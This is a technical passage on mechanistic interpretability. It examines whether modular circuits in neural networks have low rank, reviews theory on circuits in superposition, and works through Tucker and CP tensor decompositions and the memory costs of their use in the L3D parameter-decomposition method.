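### Four invented circuits

The table applies the argument to circuits whose function is known, using a single weight matrix in a layer assumed to have 256 dimensions.

| What the circuit does | Input directions | Output directions | Rank needed |
|---|---|---|---|
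| Reads one feature and writes one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reads five features and gives a separate response to each | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Suggests the next word in French text | up to 256 | up to 256 | up to 256 |
| Copies its whole input | 256 | 256 | 256 |

The argument best fits the circuit for one feature, but even there the matrix after the nonlinearity may need a rank higher than one.

The rank of a circuit that uses five features depends on what it does with them. If it only adds their strengths, rank one is enough. Chrisman and colleagues built a toy model in which inputs come in groups of five that are always present or absent together, and expected each group's circuit to have rank five. The five strengths still vary separately, so the activations span five directions even though the inputs appear together. If the strengths always kept the same proportions, the activations would lie along one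 line and rank one would be enough.

A circuit can be rarely active and still involve many features. If 1% of the training text is French, the French circuit is idle 99% of the time. But when it runs, it has to distinguish thousands of words and respond differently to each, and their directions could easily fill all 256 dimensions. Chrisman and colleagues expect "modular, sparsely active" circuits to have low rank, but the proof doesn't use sparsity. One could reply that "French" is too broad to count as a circuit, and that the real circuits each handle a word or a small group of words. That may be right, but it makes the first premise true by definition and leaves open whether the network's computation divides up that way.

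The copying circuit is a stronger counterexample to the idea that modular circuits have low rank. Suppose part of an attention layer copies everything stored about the earlier word whenever a text repeats itself. This circuit does one thing, can be described in a sentence, and may run only occasionally, so it is about as modular as a circuit can be. But its weight matrix is the identity, and the best rank-25 approximation misses 231 of the 256 directions, an error of 95%. A rank limit would force L3D to split the circuit or keep only its most heavily used directions.

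A frequently used circuit doesn't necessarily have high rank. A circuit that runs on every token, perhaps to mark the token's position in the sentence, might need only one direction. Chrisman and colleagues wonder whether a decomposition should include circuits that are relevant to every output, which they compare to scaffolding. A limit on rank doesn't settle this question, because it neither favours nor excludes such circuits.

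### Low rank without modularity

The converse fails outright: a low-rank piece of a network need not be a circuit. The pieces that SVD returns for the pentagon network are an example. With one corner of the pentagon on the horizontal axis, one of them is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.31&-0.81&-0.81&0.31\end{pmatrix}.$$

This single outer product responds to all five features, so it is in use whenever any of them is present.

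A higher rank limit allows another kind of mixture, since a direction of rank 25 could hold 25 unrelated rank-one circuits. L3D discourages this through top-k selection, which penalizes combining circuits that act on different inputs. The rank limit only narrows the set of directions that training can choose from.

Rank also describes one matrix at a time, while a circuit may span many. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in six matrices, two in each of three layers, using one outer product in each matrix, so that the circuit has rank one in every matrix. Braun and colleagues measure a component's simplicity by adding up its ranks over all matrices, which gives six here, the same as for a rank-six circuit confined to one matrix. L3D limits the rank in each matrix separately, so it doesn't discourage a circuit from spreading over many matrices.

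Rank and depth can substitute for each other. In many networks, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Six such layers with one outer product each can compute roughly what one matrix of rank six computes, so a circuit may handle many features even if every matrix in it has low rank. This mattered little in L3D's language-model test, which covered a single attention block, but it would matter in a decomposition of a whole model.

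### How many circuits fit in one network

Chrisman and colleagues say they chose their ranks "somewhat arbitrarily", and suggest that the theory of circuits in superposition may one day help choose better ones. The theory concerns how many small circuits a network can hold when they share its weights, and how badly they interfere with each other.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) began this line of work by studying logic gates. It considers a layer that receives many yes-or-no features, only a few of them present at a time, and must compute for every pair whether both are present. The obvious design gives each pair its own neuron, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. For 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons.

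Their design shares neurons between pairs of features. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are present. Averaging the neurons connected to both features in a pair shows whether both are present. If they are, all of these neurons fire. If only one is, a neuron fires only when another feature in its subset is also present, which is rare. The number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features.

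The power is eight, however. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that for a million features, the eighth power of the logarithm is about 25 billion. The result describes the limit of very large networks and does not predict the size of a real one.

Each of these gates has rank one, the lowest possible, because the weights that connect a pair to its group of neurons are all equal and so form a single outer product. Each of those weights is also used for many other pairs, so this is an example of circuit superposition.

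Reading gates off a stored list of features takes much less width than that figure suggests. Li and colleagues studied a related one-layer task with random feature directions, in which each pair has its own readout unit. When $s$ of $m$ features are present and $s$ is much smaller than $m$, the stored vector needs about $16\,s\log m$ dimensions for the expected number of errors to vanish with ordinary thresholds. If the thresholds are optimised and all the answers only have to be right with high probability, about $2\,s\log m$ dimensions are enough.

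Deeper circuits need more neurons per layer, because each layer's errors carry into the next. Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that reduce these errors, and show that a network with $N$ neurons per layer can then imitate a sparse logic circuit about $N^{1.5}$ gates wide. Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that for a broad class of problems, computing $m$ features takes at least on the order of $m\log m$ parameters. A layer of $N$ neurons has about $N^2$ weights, so it can compute at most a little under $N^2$ features for these problems, whatever the design.

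Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, moved from logic gates to arbitrary small networks packed into a large one. They distinguished two kinds of interference. The small networks' activations overlap in the residual stream, so each network reads in a little of the others' signals. The small networks also share neurons, so a shared neuron receives conflicting inputs when two of them are active at once. Copying each small network's neurons onto several neurons of the large network and averaging the copies deals with the conflicts in shared neurons, which leaves the overlap in the residual stream as the main constraint. Bushnaq and Mendel concluded that the number of small networks that can fit grows with the number of weights in the large network, not the number of neurons. Their error calculation for several layers was wrong, but the conclusion still holds.

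The corrected version is due to Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*. Take $C$ circuits, each $d$ neurons wide, and a large network $N$ neurons wide. Each weight matrix of the large network is a sum over the circuits,

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} E_c\,w_c\,U_c,$$

where $U_c$ picks out circuit $c$'s activations from the large layer, $w_c$ is the circuit's own $d$-by-$d$ weight matrix, and $E_c$ spreads the result over the large network's neurons. As $w_c$ has only $d$ rows, each circuit's share of $W$ has rank at most $d$. So the theory assumes low rank and cannot be evidence for it. What it provides is a price. If at most $z$ circuits are active at a time, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the number that fit is

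$$C_{\max} \approx \frac{N^2}{z^2d^2}.$$

Doubling the width of the circuits means a network can fit only a quarter as many. If training rewards a network for holding as many circuits as possible, it also favours narrow circuits, which have low rank.

The square in this formula comes from how noise travels. Signals from the active circuits leak into inactive ones that share neurons with them. At the next layer some of that leakage comes back into the active circuits. An inactive circuit's activations are zero, but its weights are still there, so all $C$ circuits contribute noise and not just the $z$ active ones. After layer $l$ (from the second layer on), the typical error is of the order of

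$$\sqrt{(l-1)\,z\,C\,\frac{d^2}{N^2}}.$$

A toy model with one computing layer never meets this noise, which is worth remembering, since so many toy models have only one.

Noise stays low because a neuron that serves only inactive circuits stays off and passes nothing on. This works only if each circuit uses a small fraction of the neurons. Linsefors expects circuits to use so few neurons in practically any design with several layers, and reports preliminary experiments in which toy models connected their circuits to few neurons only after she added noise to the inputs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that the published designs generally rely on sparse weights, and studies dense circuits for checking pairs. That task takes a single layer, so dense solutions to it would not contradict her expectation.

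A circuit can have low rank even if it uses many neurons. For example, if a circuit is four neurons wide and the large network contains six copies of each neuron, the circuit occupies 24 neurons, but its share of each matrix still has rank four.

In *Rotations in Superposition*, Linsefors and Bushnaq tested the theory with those sizes. They set the weights of a network 1,000 neurons wide by hand so that it held 557 circuits, each of which rotates a two-dimensional vector once per layer when a switch is on. The network would have had room for 250 circuits if each had its own neurons, and the formula without its constants and logarithms gives a limit of 62,500.

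Even with 557 circuits, the average circuit did better than a trivial guess for only the first three of five rotations. With two circuits active at once, the first rotation was the only one on which all 557 succeeded, and with three active, at least one circuit failed on that rotation too. The errors multiplied once they were large enough to switch on neurons that should have been off. According to the author's reply to a reader, the calculations hold up when $C(d/N)^2$ is below 0.004. For this network, that means fewer than 250 circuits, which would have fitted without any sharing.

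*Block structured computation in superposition* describes a more specialised design that fits more circuits when exactly one is active. It reaches $N^2/d^2$ circuits with no error, but needs two extra layers and some extra width. For the sizes above, that would be 62,500 circuits in a network about 1,260 neurons wide.

Training may not find arrangements like these. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions, and took its low loss as a sign that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Shi and colleagues review later work that traced this advantage to an incidental feature of the set-up, which mixed the inputs into the target outputs. Without the mixing, the advantage disappeared and the network computed only half of the functions. A further experiment used the fourth power of the error instead of the square, which penalizes large errors more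 heavily. The network then shared neurons between functions. Each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve functions.

Large language models may be less crowded than the theory allows. Bushnaq remarks in *Rotations in Superposition* that his early decompositions of GPT-2 Small seldom find more rank-one components in a layer than the layer has neurons, which is far fewer than one per weight. If this holds up, lack of space is probably not what keeps circuits low-rank, and the case for low rank depends on how many features each circuit handles.

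## Tucker decomposition of a parameter direction

To keep a direction at low rank throughout training, L3D has to store it in a form whose rank cannot exceed the limit. Chrisman and colleagues use the Tucker decomposition, which writes an array of numbers as a small core array multiplied by a matrix along each of its indices. It works for any number of indices, which is convenient because a network's parameters come in several shapes: a bias has one index, a weight matrix has two, and the weights of a convolution have four. In the published experiments, however, this generality makes almost no difference, because nearly every piece of a direction reduces to either an ordinary low-rank matrix or an unrestricted list.

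*Tensor Decompositions for Data Science* (Ballard and Kolda, 2025) traces Tucker decomposition to Hitchcock in 1927 and to Tucker, who published it in a psychology journal in 1966 as a form of factor analysis for data with three indices. Such data might give a score for each combination of person, test and occasion. The decomposition summarises the scores with a few types each of person, test and occasion, and a small core that records how the types combine.

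### The core and the factor matrices

An array with any number of indices is a tensor, and each index is a mode. For a three-way array with entries $x_{ijk}$, the Tucker decomposition is

$$x_{ijk} = \sum_{\alpha=1}^{q}\sum_{\beta=1}^{r}\sum_{\gamma=1}^{s} g_{\alpha\beta\gamma}\,u_{i\alpha}\,v_{j\beta}\,w_{k\gamma}.$$

The $q\times r\times s$ array $G$ is the core, and the matrices $U$, $V$ and $W$ are the factor matrices, one for each mode. The core's dimensions, $[q, r, s]$, are the Tucker rank. Each column of a factor matrix is a pattern along its mode, and each entry of the core sets the strength of one combination of patterns, one from each mode.

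This can be written more compactly as $X = G\times_1 U\times_2 V\times_3 W$, where $\times_n$ means treating each line of numbers along mode $n$ as a vector and multiplying it by the matrix. The modes can be multiplied in any order.

Ballard and Kolda give a 3-by-3-by-3 example that is small enough to check by hand. Its core has two slices,

$$G_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

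and its factor matrices are

$$U=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying along the first two modes turns each slice of the core into a 3-by-3 matrix:

$$UG_1V^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&-2&-1\\1&3&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad UG_2V^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&-1&-1\\0&2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

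The third mode mixes these two matrices according to the rows of $W$. The first row is $(0,1)$, so the first slice of $X$ is the second matrix. The last row is $(1,0)$, so the last slice is the first matrix. The middle row is $(1,1)$, so the middle slice is their sum:

$$X_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&-1&-1\\0&2&1\end{pmatrix},\quad X_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0\\1&-3&-2\\1&5&2\end{pmatrix},\quad X_3=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&-2&-1\\1&3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

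The long formula gives the same answer. For the entry in row 3 and column 2 of the middle slice, the relevant rows of $U$, $V$ and $W$ are all $(1,1)$, so the formula sums the eight entries of the core to get 5.

### Unfolding and the smallest possible core

To find how small a core can be, one unfolds the array into a matrix. The unfolding along mode 1 keeps the first index as the row and places the slices side by side:

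$$X_{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&2&2&0&1&1&0\\1&-1&-1&1&-3&-2&0&-2&-1\\0&2&1&1&5&2&1&3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row is the sum of the other two, so this matrix has rank 2. Along mode 2, the middle column of every slice equals the first column plus twice the third. Along mode 3, the middle slice is the sum of the other two. All three unfoldings have rank 2, so the smallest core that reproduces the array exactly is 2-by-2-by-2.

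The size of the smallest exact core along each mode equals the rank of the tensor's unfolding along that mode. A matrix has only two unfoldings, itself and its transpose, and their ranks are equal. With three or more modes the ranks can differ, but none can exceed the product of the others, because that product is the number of columns in the core's unfolding along that mode. For example, a 5-by-2-by-1 core unfolds along its first mode into a matrix with five rows and two columns. The rank of this matrix is at most 2, so a factor matrix with two columns could replace the one with five. A Tucker rank chosen in advance can therefore overstate the true rank, as several of L3D's do.

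### Computing a decomposition

When the array is already known, the standard method is the higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD). Tucker proposed it in 1966, and De Lathauwer and colleagues popularised it under its present name in 2000. It has two steps:

1. For each mode, unfold the array and compute the SVD of the resulting matrix. Keep as many of the leading left singular vectors as the chosen rank allows. They become the columns of that mode's factor matrix.
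2. Multiply the array along every mode by the transposed factor matrix. The result is the core.

HOSVD with rank $[2,2,2]$ also reproduces the example array exactly, but with different factors. The columns of $U$ are $(0.30, -0.51, 0.81)$ and $(0.76, 0.64, 0.12)$ instead of $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,-1,1)$. Both pairs span the same plane, because the first entry of each column is the sum of the other two.

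A faster variant shrinks the array along each mode before processing the next, so the later SVDs are smaller. Neither version is guaranteed to find the best decomposition for a given rank, but for an array with $d$ modes, the error of each is at most $\sqrt d$ times the smallest possible error.

Another option is to update the factor matrices in turn, a method Kroonenberg and De Leeuw introduced in 1980 that is now called higher-order orthogonal iteration. It starts with a guess for every factor matrix. To update one factor, it holds the others fixed, compresses the array along their modes, and takes the leading singular vectors of the result as the new factor. It cycles through the factors repeatedly in this way. Ballard and Kolda report that two rounds from a random start can be enough to match the other methods.

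L3D can't use any of these because it has no finished direction to decompose. It learns the directions while it learns to reconstruct gradients, so it trains the entries of the core and the factor matrices directly to reduce the reconstruction error. Both $V^{in}$, which turns gradients into coefficients, and $V^{out}$, whose columns are the directions, have this Tucker form.

Nor does L3D need to multiply the factors out to compute a coefficient. Suppose that the part of a row of $V^{in}$ for one weight matrix is $ACB^\top$, with core $C$ and factor matrices $A$ and $B$, and that the matching part of the gradient is the matrix $\Gamma$. The dot product of the two is

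$$\langle ACB^\top, \Gamma\rangle = \langle C, A^\top\Gamma B\rangle.$$

One can therefore compress the gradient to the size of the core first and take the dot product there.

### What gradient descent can find

Training the factors by gradient descent raises the question of whether it can get stuck. Frandsen and Ge (2020), in *Optimization Landscape of Tucker Decomposition*, study it for a known three-way array $T$ that has an exact decomposition of the chosen rank. The loss is the squared error

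$$L = \lVert T - G\times_1U\times_2V\times_3W\rVert^2 .$$

Many settings of the core and factors give the same array. For example, multiplying all three factor matrices by 10 and dividing the core by 1,000 leaves the array unchanged, but makes the gradient for the core 1,000 times larger and the gradients for the factors 10 times smaller. Gradient descent then needs tiny steps and makes slow progress.

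Frandsen and Ge therefore add a penalty that keeps the core and factors balanced. In the notation used here it is the square of

$$\lVert U^\top U - G_{(1)}G_{(1)}^\top\rVert^2+\lVert V^\top V - G_{(2)}G_{(2)}^\top\rVert^2+\lVert W^\top W - G_{(3)}G_{(3)}^\top\rVert^2,$$

multiplied by any positive weight, where $G_{(n)}$ is the unfolding of the core along mode $n$. They prove that every local minimum of the penalised loss reproduces $T$ exactly. In other words, there are no bad valleys. The proof takes any point that falls short and finds a small change that improves it: restoring the balance, removing patterns that $T$ doesn't contain, adding patterns that are missing, or correcting the core.

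To show that the penalty is necessary, they take a target that is the outer product of three unit vectors. The core is a single number, set to zero, and each factor is a unit vector perpendicular to the matching vector in the target. The product of the core and factors is zero, so the squared error is 1, and the gradient is also zero. Along any straight line from this point, the error either stays constant or rises at first.

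The point is strictly a saddle, though Frandsen and Ge treat it as a bad local minimum, because the error decreases along a curved path. Tilting each factor towards the target by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and increasing the core to $\varepsilon^3$ lowers the squared error by about $\varepsilon^6$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is one part in a million, so this path would hardly help gradient descent in practice. But because the point is a saddle, the example leaves open whether the theorem fails without the penalty.

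Flat saddles are a problem even with the penalty. When the core and all the factors are zero, moving them by $\varepsilon$ changes the loss by at most about $\varepsilon^4$, so ordinary gradient descent may stay near that point for a long time. Frandsen and Ge prove that a local search reaches an approximate solution in polynomial time, but they designed the search specifically to escape such points.

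Their theorem has little direct bearing on L3D, which fits many directions to changing gradients, selects a few of them at a time, and can't be expected to fit exactly. L3D's published loss also has no balancing penalty. L3D rescales each direction to length one after every update, which fixes the size of the product but not the balance between core and factors. Its optimiser, AdamW, adapts the step size to each number it trains, which should make an imbalance less harmful. In one of their toy models, Chrisman and colleagues found that training often got stuck in local minima unless they supplied more directions than the model had circuits. The difficulty there seems to be in dividing the circuits among the directions, which the theorem doesn't cover.

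### The CP form and singular value decomposition

The canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition writes an array as a sum of outer products,

$$x_{ijk}=\sum_{\rho=1}^{R}\lambda_\rho\,a_{i\rho}\,b_{j\rho}\,c_{k\rho}.$$

A CP decomposition is a Tucker decomposition with a diagonal core. The $r$-th pattern in each mode combines only with the $r$-th patterns in the other modes, whereas a full core allows every combination. The CP rank is the smallest number of patterns per mode, $R$, that gives an exact fit.

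*Tensor Decompositions and Applications* (Kolda and Bader, 2009) describes CP and Tucker as two extensions of the SVD to arrays with more than two modes. The SVD of a matrix has a diagonal core, which holds the singular values, and perpendicular patterns on each side. With three or more modes, an exact decomposition usually can't have both. CP keeps the diagonal core, while Tucker's patterns can always be made perpendicular.

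Ballard and Kolda's array has Tucker rank $[2,2,2]$ but CP rank 3. If two outer products could reproduce the array, two would also suffice for its core, and the core's slices would have the form $G_1=PD_1Q^\top$ and $G_2=PD_2Q^\top$ with $D_1$ and $D_2$ diagonal. Since $G_2$ is the identity, the columns of $P$ would be two independent eigenvectors of $G_1$, but $G_1$ has only one eigenvector, up to scaling.

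Yet two outer products can come as close as one likes. Change the lower right entry of $G_1$ from 1 to $1+\varepsilon$, and the core is exactly

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1/\varepsilon\end{pmatrix}\circ\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\circ\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\circ\begin{pmatrix}1/\varepsilon\\1\end{pmatrix}\circ\begin{pmatrix}1+\varepsilon\\1\end{pmatrix},$$

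where $\circ$ is the outer product. For an error of 0.01 in the core, each term contains entries of about 100 that cancel almost completely. For a smaller error the entries have to be larger still, so there is no best approximation with two terms.

Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) note in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* that for some array shapes and ranks, a whole region of arrays has no best CP approximation, not just isolated ones. Computing the CP rank is also NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large array. Finding the smallest exact Tucker rank, by contrast, requires computing only the ranks of a few matrices.

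In return, a CP decomposition is often unique. Let the k-rank of a factor matrix be the largest number $k$ such that every set of $k$ columns is linearly independent. By Kruskal's theorem, an exact CP decomposition of an array with $N$ modes into $R$ terms is unique, apart from the order and scaling of the terms, if the k-ranks of its factor matrices add up to at least $2R+N-1$. For example, a decomposition with three modes, two terms and independent columns in each factor matrix meets this condition, because the k-ranks add up to 6 and the threshold is also 6. When the decomposition is unique, one could hope to interpret each term separately.

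However, the theorem never applies to a matrix, because the two k-ranks would have to add up to $2R+1$ and neither can exceed $R$. Replacing Tucker with CP would therefore not make L3D's patterns unique in a language model's weight matrices.

### The shapes L3D uses

L3D splits each direction by weight array and stores each piece in Tucker form with its own rank. A direction that covers four matrices and a bias therefore has five independent Tucker ranks.

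In their two tests on real networks, Chrisman and colleagues set each rank to about a tenth of the corresponding size. One test used an attention block in a small language model trained on TinyStories, a dataset of children's stories. The other used a convolutional block in MobileNet-v3-small, an image classifier. The paper's main text lists these as attention block 7 and convolutional block 4, but the appendix lists layer 4 of the language model and layer 7 of the image model. The last column of the table gives the restriction that applies if every direction has its own factor matrices.

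| Weights | Size of the array | Tucker rank | Actual restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: query, key, value and output matrices | 256 × 256 | [25, 25] | rank 25 |
| Attention: output bias | 256 | [25] | none |
| Convolution that widens the signal | 120 × 40 × 1 × 1 | [12, 4, 1, 1] | rank 4 |
| Convolution with 5-by-5 kernels | 120 × 1 × 5 × 5 | [12, 1, 5, 5] | 12 basic kernels |
| Two layers that rescale the channels | 32 × 120 × 1 × 1 and 120 × 32 × 1 × 1 | [3, 12, 1, 1] and [12, 3, 1, 1] | rank 3 |
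| Convolution that narrows the signal | 48 × 120 × 1 × 1 | [4, 12, 1, 1] | rank 4 |
| Biases and normalisation weights | 32, 48 or 120 | [3], [4] or [12] | none |

For the attention matrices, the Tucker form is $ACB^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ are 256-by-25 and the core $C$ is 25-by-25. The core is redundant, because products of two matrices, without a core, describe exactly the same pieces. Since $AC$ is also 256-by-25, $(AC)B^\top$ is already such a product. Conversely, any matrix of rank 25 or less can be written as a product of this kind, and using the identity as the core puts it in Tucker form.

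The core may still affect training. If both factors of a plain product start at zero, moving them by $\varepsilon$ changes the product by about $\varepsilon^2$. With a core between them that also starts at zero and moves by $\varepsilon$, the change is only about $\varepsilon^3$, so the saddle at zero is flatter.

The 1-by-1 convolutions are also matrices, with two extra modes of size one. The smaller of a matrix's two Tucker ranks limits its rank. A 12-by-4 core has rank at most 4, so the larger factor matrix needs only four columns instead of twelve.

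A list has only one mode, so its Tucker form is a factor matrix times a short list. Any list can be written this way using a factor matrix whose only column is the list itself. A rank of 25 therefore doesn't restrict a bias, and it takes 25 times as many numbers as storing the bias directly.

The remaining case is the convolution with 5-by-5 kernels, the only published piece with more than two modes of significant size. It is depthwise, meaning that each of its 120 channels has its own kernel of 25 weights, which acts on that channel alone. The Tucker rank [12, 1, 5, 5] compresses the 120 channels to 12 and leaves the height and width of the kernels at their full size. The factor matrices for height and width are therefore square, and absorbing them into the core gives a 120-by-12 matrix times a 12-by-25 matrix. Tarasov and colleagues use the name Tucker-1 for a decomposition that compresses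 a single mode, and point out that it reduces to a truncated SVD.

Each direction has twelve basic kernels, and the change it makes to any one channel is a mixture of them. A circuit that sharpens vertical edges in some channels and horizontal edges in others would need only two basic kernels, however many channels it affects.

Tucker form would help more with an ordinary convolution, in which every output channel reads every input channel. For example, in a convolution with 64 output channels, 32 input channels and 5-by-5 kernels, a direction with Tucker rank [6, 3, 2, 2] could read three patterns across the input channels and write six across the output channels, with kernels built from two vertical and two horizontal profiles. A plain matrix factorisation could limit the output patterns to six, but it would leave the other three modes unrestricted. Tucker form could also help with attention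 matrices, because each one stacks the weights of several heads. Treating the heads as a separate mode would let a rank limit favour circuits that use only a few patterns across heads, which a limit of [25, 25] on the flat matrix does not do.

### Why a single factor column has no meaning

It would be natural to read the columns of $A$ and $B$ as the features that a circuit writes and reads. But training could have produced quite different columns for the same direction. Let $S$ be any invertible matrix of the right size, and replace a factor matrix $A$ in mode $n$ with $AS$. To compensate, multiply the core along the same mode by $S^{-1}$. Two multiplications along the same mode combine into one, so

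$$(G\times_n S^{-1})\times_n (AS) = G\times_n (ASS^{-1}) = G\times_n A .$$

The direction is the same, and so are its coefficients, its reconstruction error and its effect on the network.

The rank-two matrix $M$ from the introduction to rank makes the point concrete. It has the output patterns $(1,2,2)$ and $(2,1,-2)$, which form the columns of $A$, the input patterns $(2,2,1)$ and $(2,-1,-2)$, which form the columns of $B$, and a core with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. Rotate the columns of $A$ by 45 degrees within their plane (and lengthen them by $\sqrt2$, to keep the numbers whole). The new factor and core are

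$$A'=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&-1\\0&-4\end{pmatrix},\qquad C'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\-1&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $A'$ by $C'$ gives the columns $(2,4,4)$ and $(2,1,-2)$, the same as $AC$, so $A'C'B^\top$ is still $M$. But someone who inspected the first column of $A'$ would find $(3,3,0)$, an equal blend of the two original outputs. They might also read the nonzero off-diagonal entries of $C'$ as an interaction between patterns, when only the description has changed.

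Requiring the columns to be perpendicular and of length one still leaves infinitely many choices, because any rotation preserves both properties. Ballard and Kolda conclude that one cannot assign meaning to individual columns. But the space the columns span is unique, provided the core is as small as possible, so we can still use it to determine which inputs a direction can respond to.

For a matrix, SVD gives a standard choice of patterns. One makes the columns of both factors orthonormal, multiplies the leftover matrices into the core, and computes the SVD of the core, which is only 25-by-25 for L3D's attention matrices. The result gives the singular values of the whole piece and therefore its effective rank, which may be much lower than the limit. The patterns are unique if the singular values all differ, but they may not match the circuit's features, as in the pentagon network.

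L3D's method of interpreting directions avoids the problem because a direction's impact on a sample and the effect of moving along it don't depend on how the factors are rotated. For the same reason, comparisons between two training runs should use the directions rather than the factor matrices.

### Separate or shared factor matrices

The L3D paper doesn't state whether each direction has its own factor matrices or all directions share a set. The two designs restrict the directions in different ways. For one weight matrix, they are

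$$v_k = A_kC_kB_k^\top \quad\text{(separate)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad v_k = AC_kB^\top\quad\text{(shared)},$$

where $v_k$ is the piece of direction $k$ that belongs to this matrix.

When each direction has its own factors, it can read and write its own patterns. L3D adds several directions together to rebuild a gradient. Tarasov and colleagues call such a sum of Tucker terms, each with its own core and factors, a block term decomposition. The sum can have a much higher rank than its terms. For example, eleven directions of rank 25 can sum to a full-rank 256-by-256 matrix.

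With shared factors, the pieces form a three-way array whose third mode is the directions, and L3D would compress only the first two modes. All hundred directions in the language-model test would then have to use different combinations of the same 25 input patterns and the same 25 output patterns. No sum of the directions could exceed rank 25, and any part of a gradient outside those patterns would be lost no matter how many directions were added. The argument that a modular circuit handles few features doesn't support this limit on the whole set of circuits, because a hundred circuits that each read one feature might well need a hundred input patterns between them.

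Sharing the factors across directions would take far fewer numbers and make the cores comparable. A change of basis would have to apply to all the cores at once, so if two cores used the same column of $B$, their directions would read the same pattern. With separate factors, the entries of two cores are unrelated.

Some of the published shapes make more sense if the directions share factors. A rank of [25] for a bias restricts the directions if all hundred must lie in the same 25 dimensions. The shape [12, 4, 1, 1] also makes more sense, because one direction can use only four of the twelve output patterns, but several directions together could use all twelve.

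The toy-model results, however, make it very unlikely that the directions shared their factors. Chrisman and colleagues decomposed the pentagon network into five directions with rank-one pieces. If those directions had shared their factors, each core would have been a single number, and the five pieces for a given weight matrix would all have been multiples of one outer product. But the five directions matched five different features, and their weights were almost exactly parallel to the network's own feature directions. Each direction must therefore have had its own factors there, and very probably in the language and image models too, since the paper describes a single method for all its experiments. The odd ranks for biases and 1-by-1 convolutions then most likely come from applying the same one-tenth rule to every array.

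## What the compression saves and what it loses

In L3D's language-model test, the Tucker form makes each direction about 4.4 times smaller. Unrestricted directions would have fitted on an ordinary graphics card too, so the saving matters mainly for larger models. But a direction can't represent a circuit whose rank exceeds the limit, and the published reconstruction errors don't show whether any circuits were lost this way.

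### Counting the numbers

The count depends on the width of TinyStories-8M. *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) describes models with fewer than ten million parameters and an embedding dimension of 256. The configuration file in Hugging Face's *Upload GPTNeoForCausalLM*, for a model derived from TinyStories-8M, also lists a width of 256. The attention block therefore has four 256-by-256 matrices and a 256-entry bias.

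A Tucker decomposition of an array with sizes $I_n$ and ranks $R_n$ takes $\prod_n R_n$ numbers for the core and $\sum_n I_nR_n$ for the factor matrices. The totals below are for the case where each direction has its own factors.

| Part of the direction | Unrestricted | Tucker form |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four matrices | 65,536 | 25² + 2 × 256 × 25 = 13,425 |
| Bias | 256 | 25 + 256 × 25 = 6,425 |
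| Whole direction | 262,400 | 60,125 |

The bias takes up more than a tenth of the total, and storing it directly would raise the saving from 4.4 to 4.9 times.

L3D learned 100 directions for this block and needs two maps, $V^{in}$ and $V^{out}$. Together they hold 12 million numbers, about 46 times as many as the block has weights. (If all directions shared their factors, the two maps would take only about 620,000 numbers, but the toy-model results make that design unlikely.)

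The full-rank directions that Chrisman and colleagues ruled out as too resource-intensive would take 52.5 million numbers for this block. The AdamW optimiser keeps a gradient and two running averages for every number it trains, so at four bytes each, the full-rank version needs about 840 MB of memory and the Tucker version about 190 MB. Both are small by current standards. Memory is a much stronger reason to avoid full-rank directions in a block 4,096 wide, where the same calculation gives about 215 GB.

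How much a rank limit helps there depends on how it scales. Under L3D's one-tenth rule, the saving for a matrix of width $n$ is

$$\frac{n^2}{2n(0.1n)+(0.1n)^2} = \frac{1}{0.21} \approx 4.8,$$

whatever the width, which leaves 45 GB for the wider block. A fixed rank of 25 would save a factor of 82 and bring the total below 3 GB. The fixed rank also fits the argument for low-rank circuits better. If a circuit's rank depends on how many features it handles, it has no reason to grow in proportion to the width of the model.

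The saving is smaller still in the image model. The depthwise convolution has 120 kernels of 25 weights each, or 3,000 numbers. Its Tucker form takes 1,791: 300 for the core, 1,440 for the factor matrix that mixes the channels, and 51 for the three remaining factors. Across every array in the block, the Tucker form takes 16,022 numbers instead of 21,968, which saves only 27%. Biases and normalisation weights, which the form doesn't restrict, make up almost half of the Tucker total, and factor columns that add nothing make up much of the rest. For example, the convolution that widens the signal has Tucker rank [12, 4, 1, 1] and takes 1,650 numbers, although a plain product of two matrices describes the same set of rank-4 pieces with 640. Storing lists directly and matrices as plain products would describe the whole block with 4,692 numbers, without restricting the directions any further.

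### Working from the factors

L3D can compute a coefficient without multiplying out the direction, as shown earlier, and it doesn't need the full gradient either. Since a text's gradient is the sum of its tokens' outer products $\delta_t h_t^\top$, a weight matrix with the piece $ACB^\top$ contributes the following to the coefficient:

$$\sum_t (A^\top\delta_t)^\top\, C\,(B^\top h_t).$$

This takes three steps for each token: compress $\delta_t$ with $A$, compress $h_t$ with $B$, and combine the two short lists through the core.

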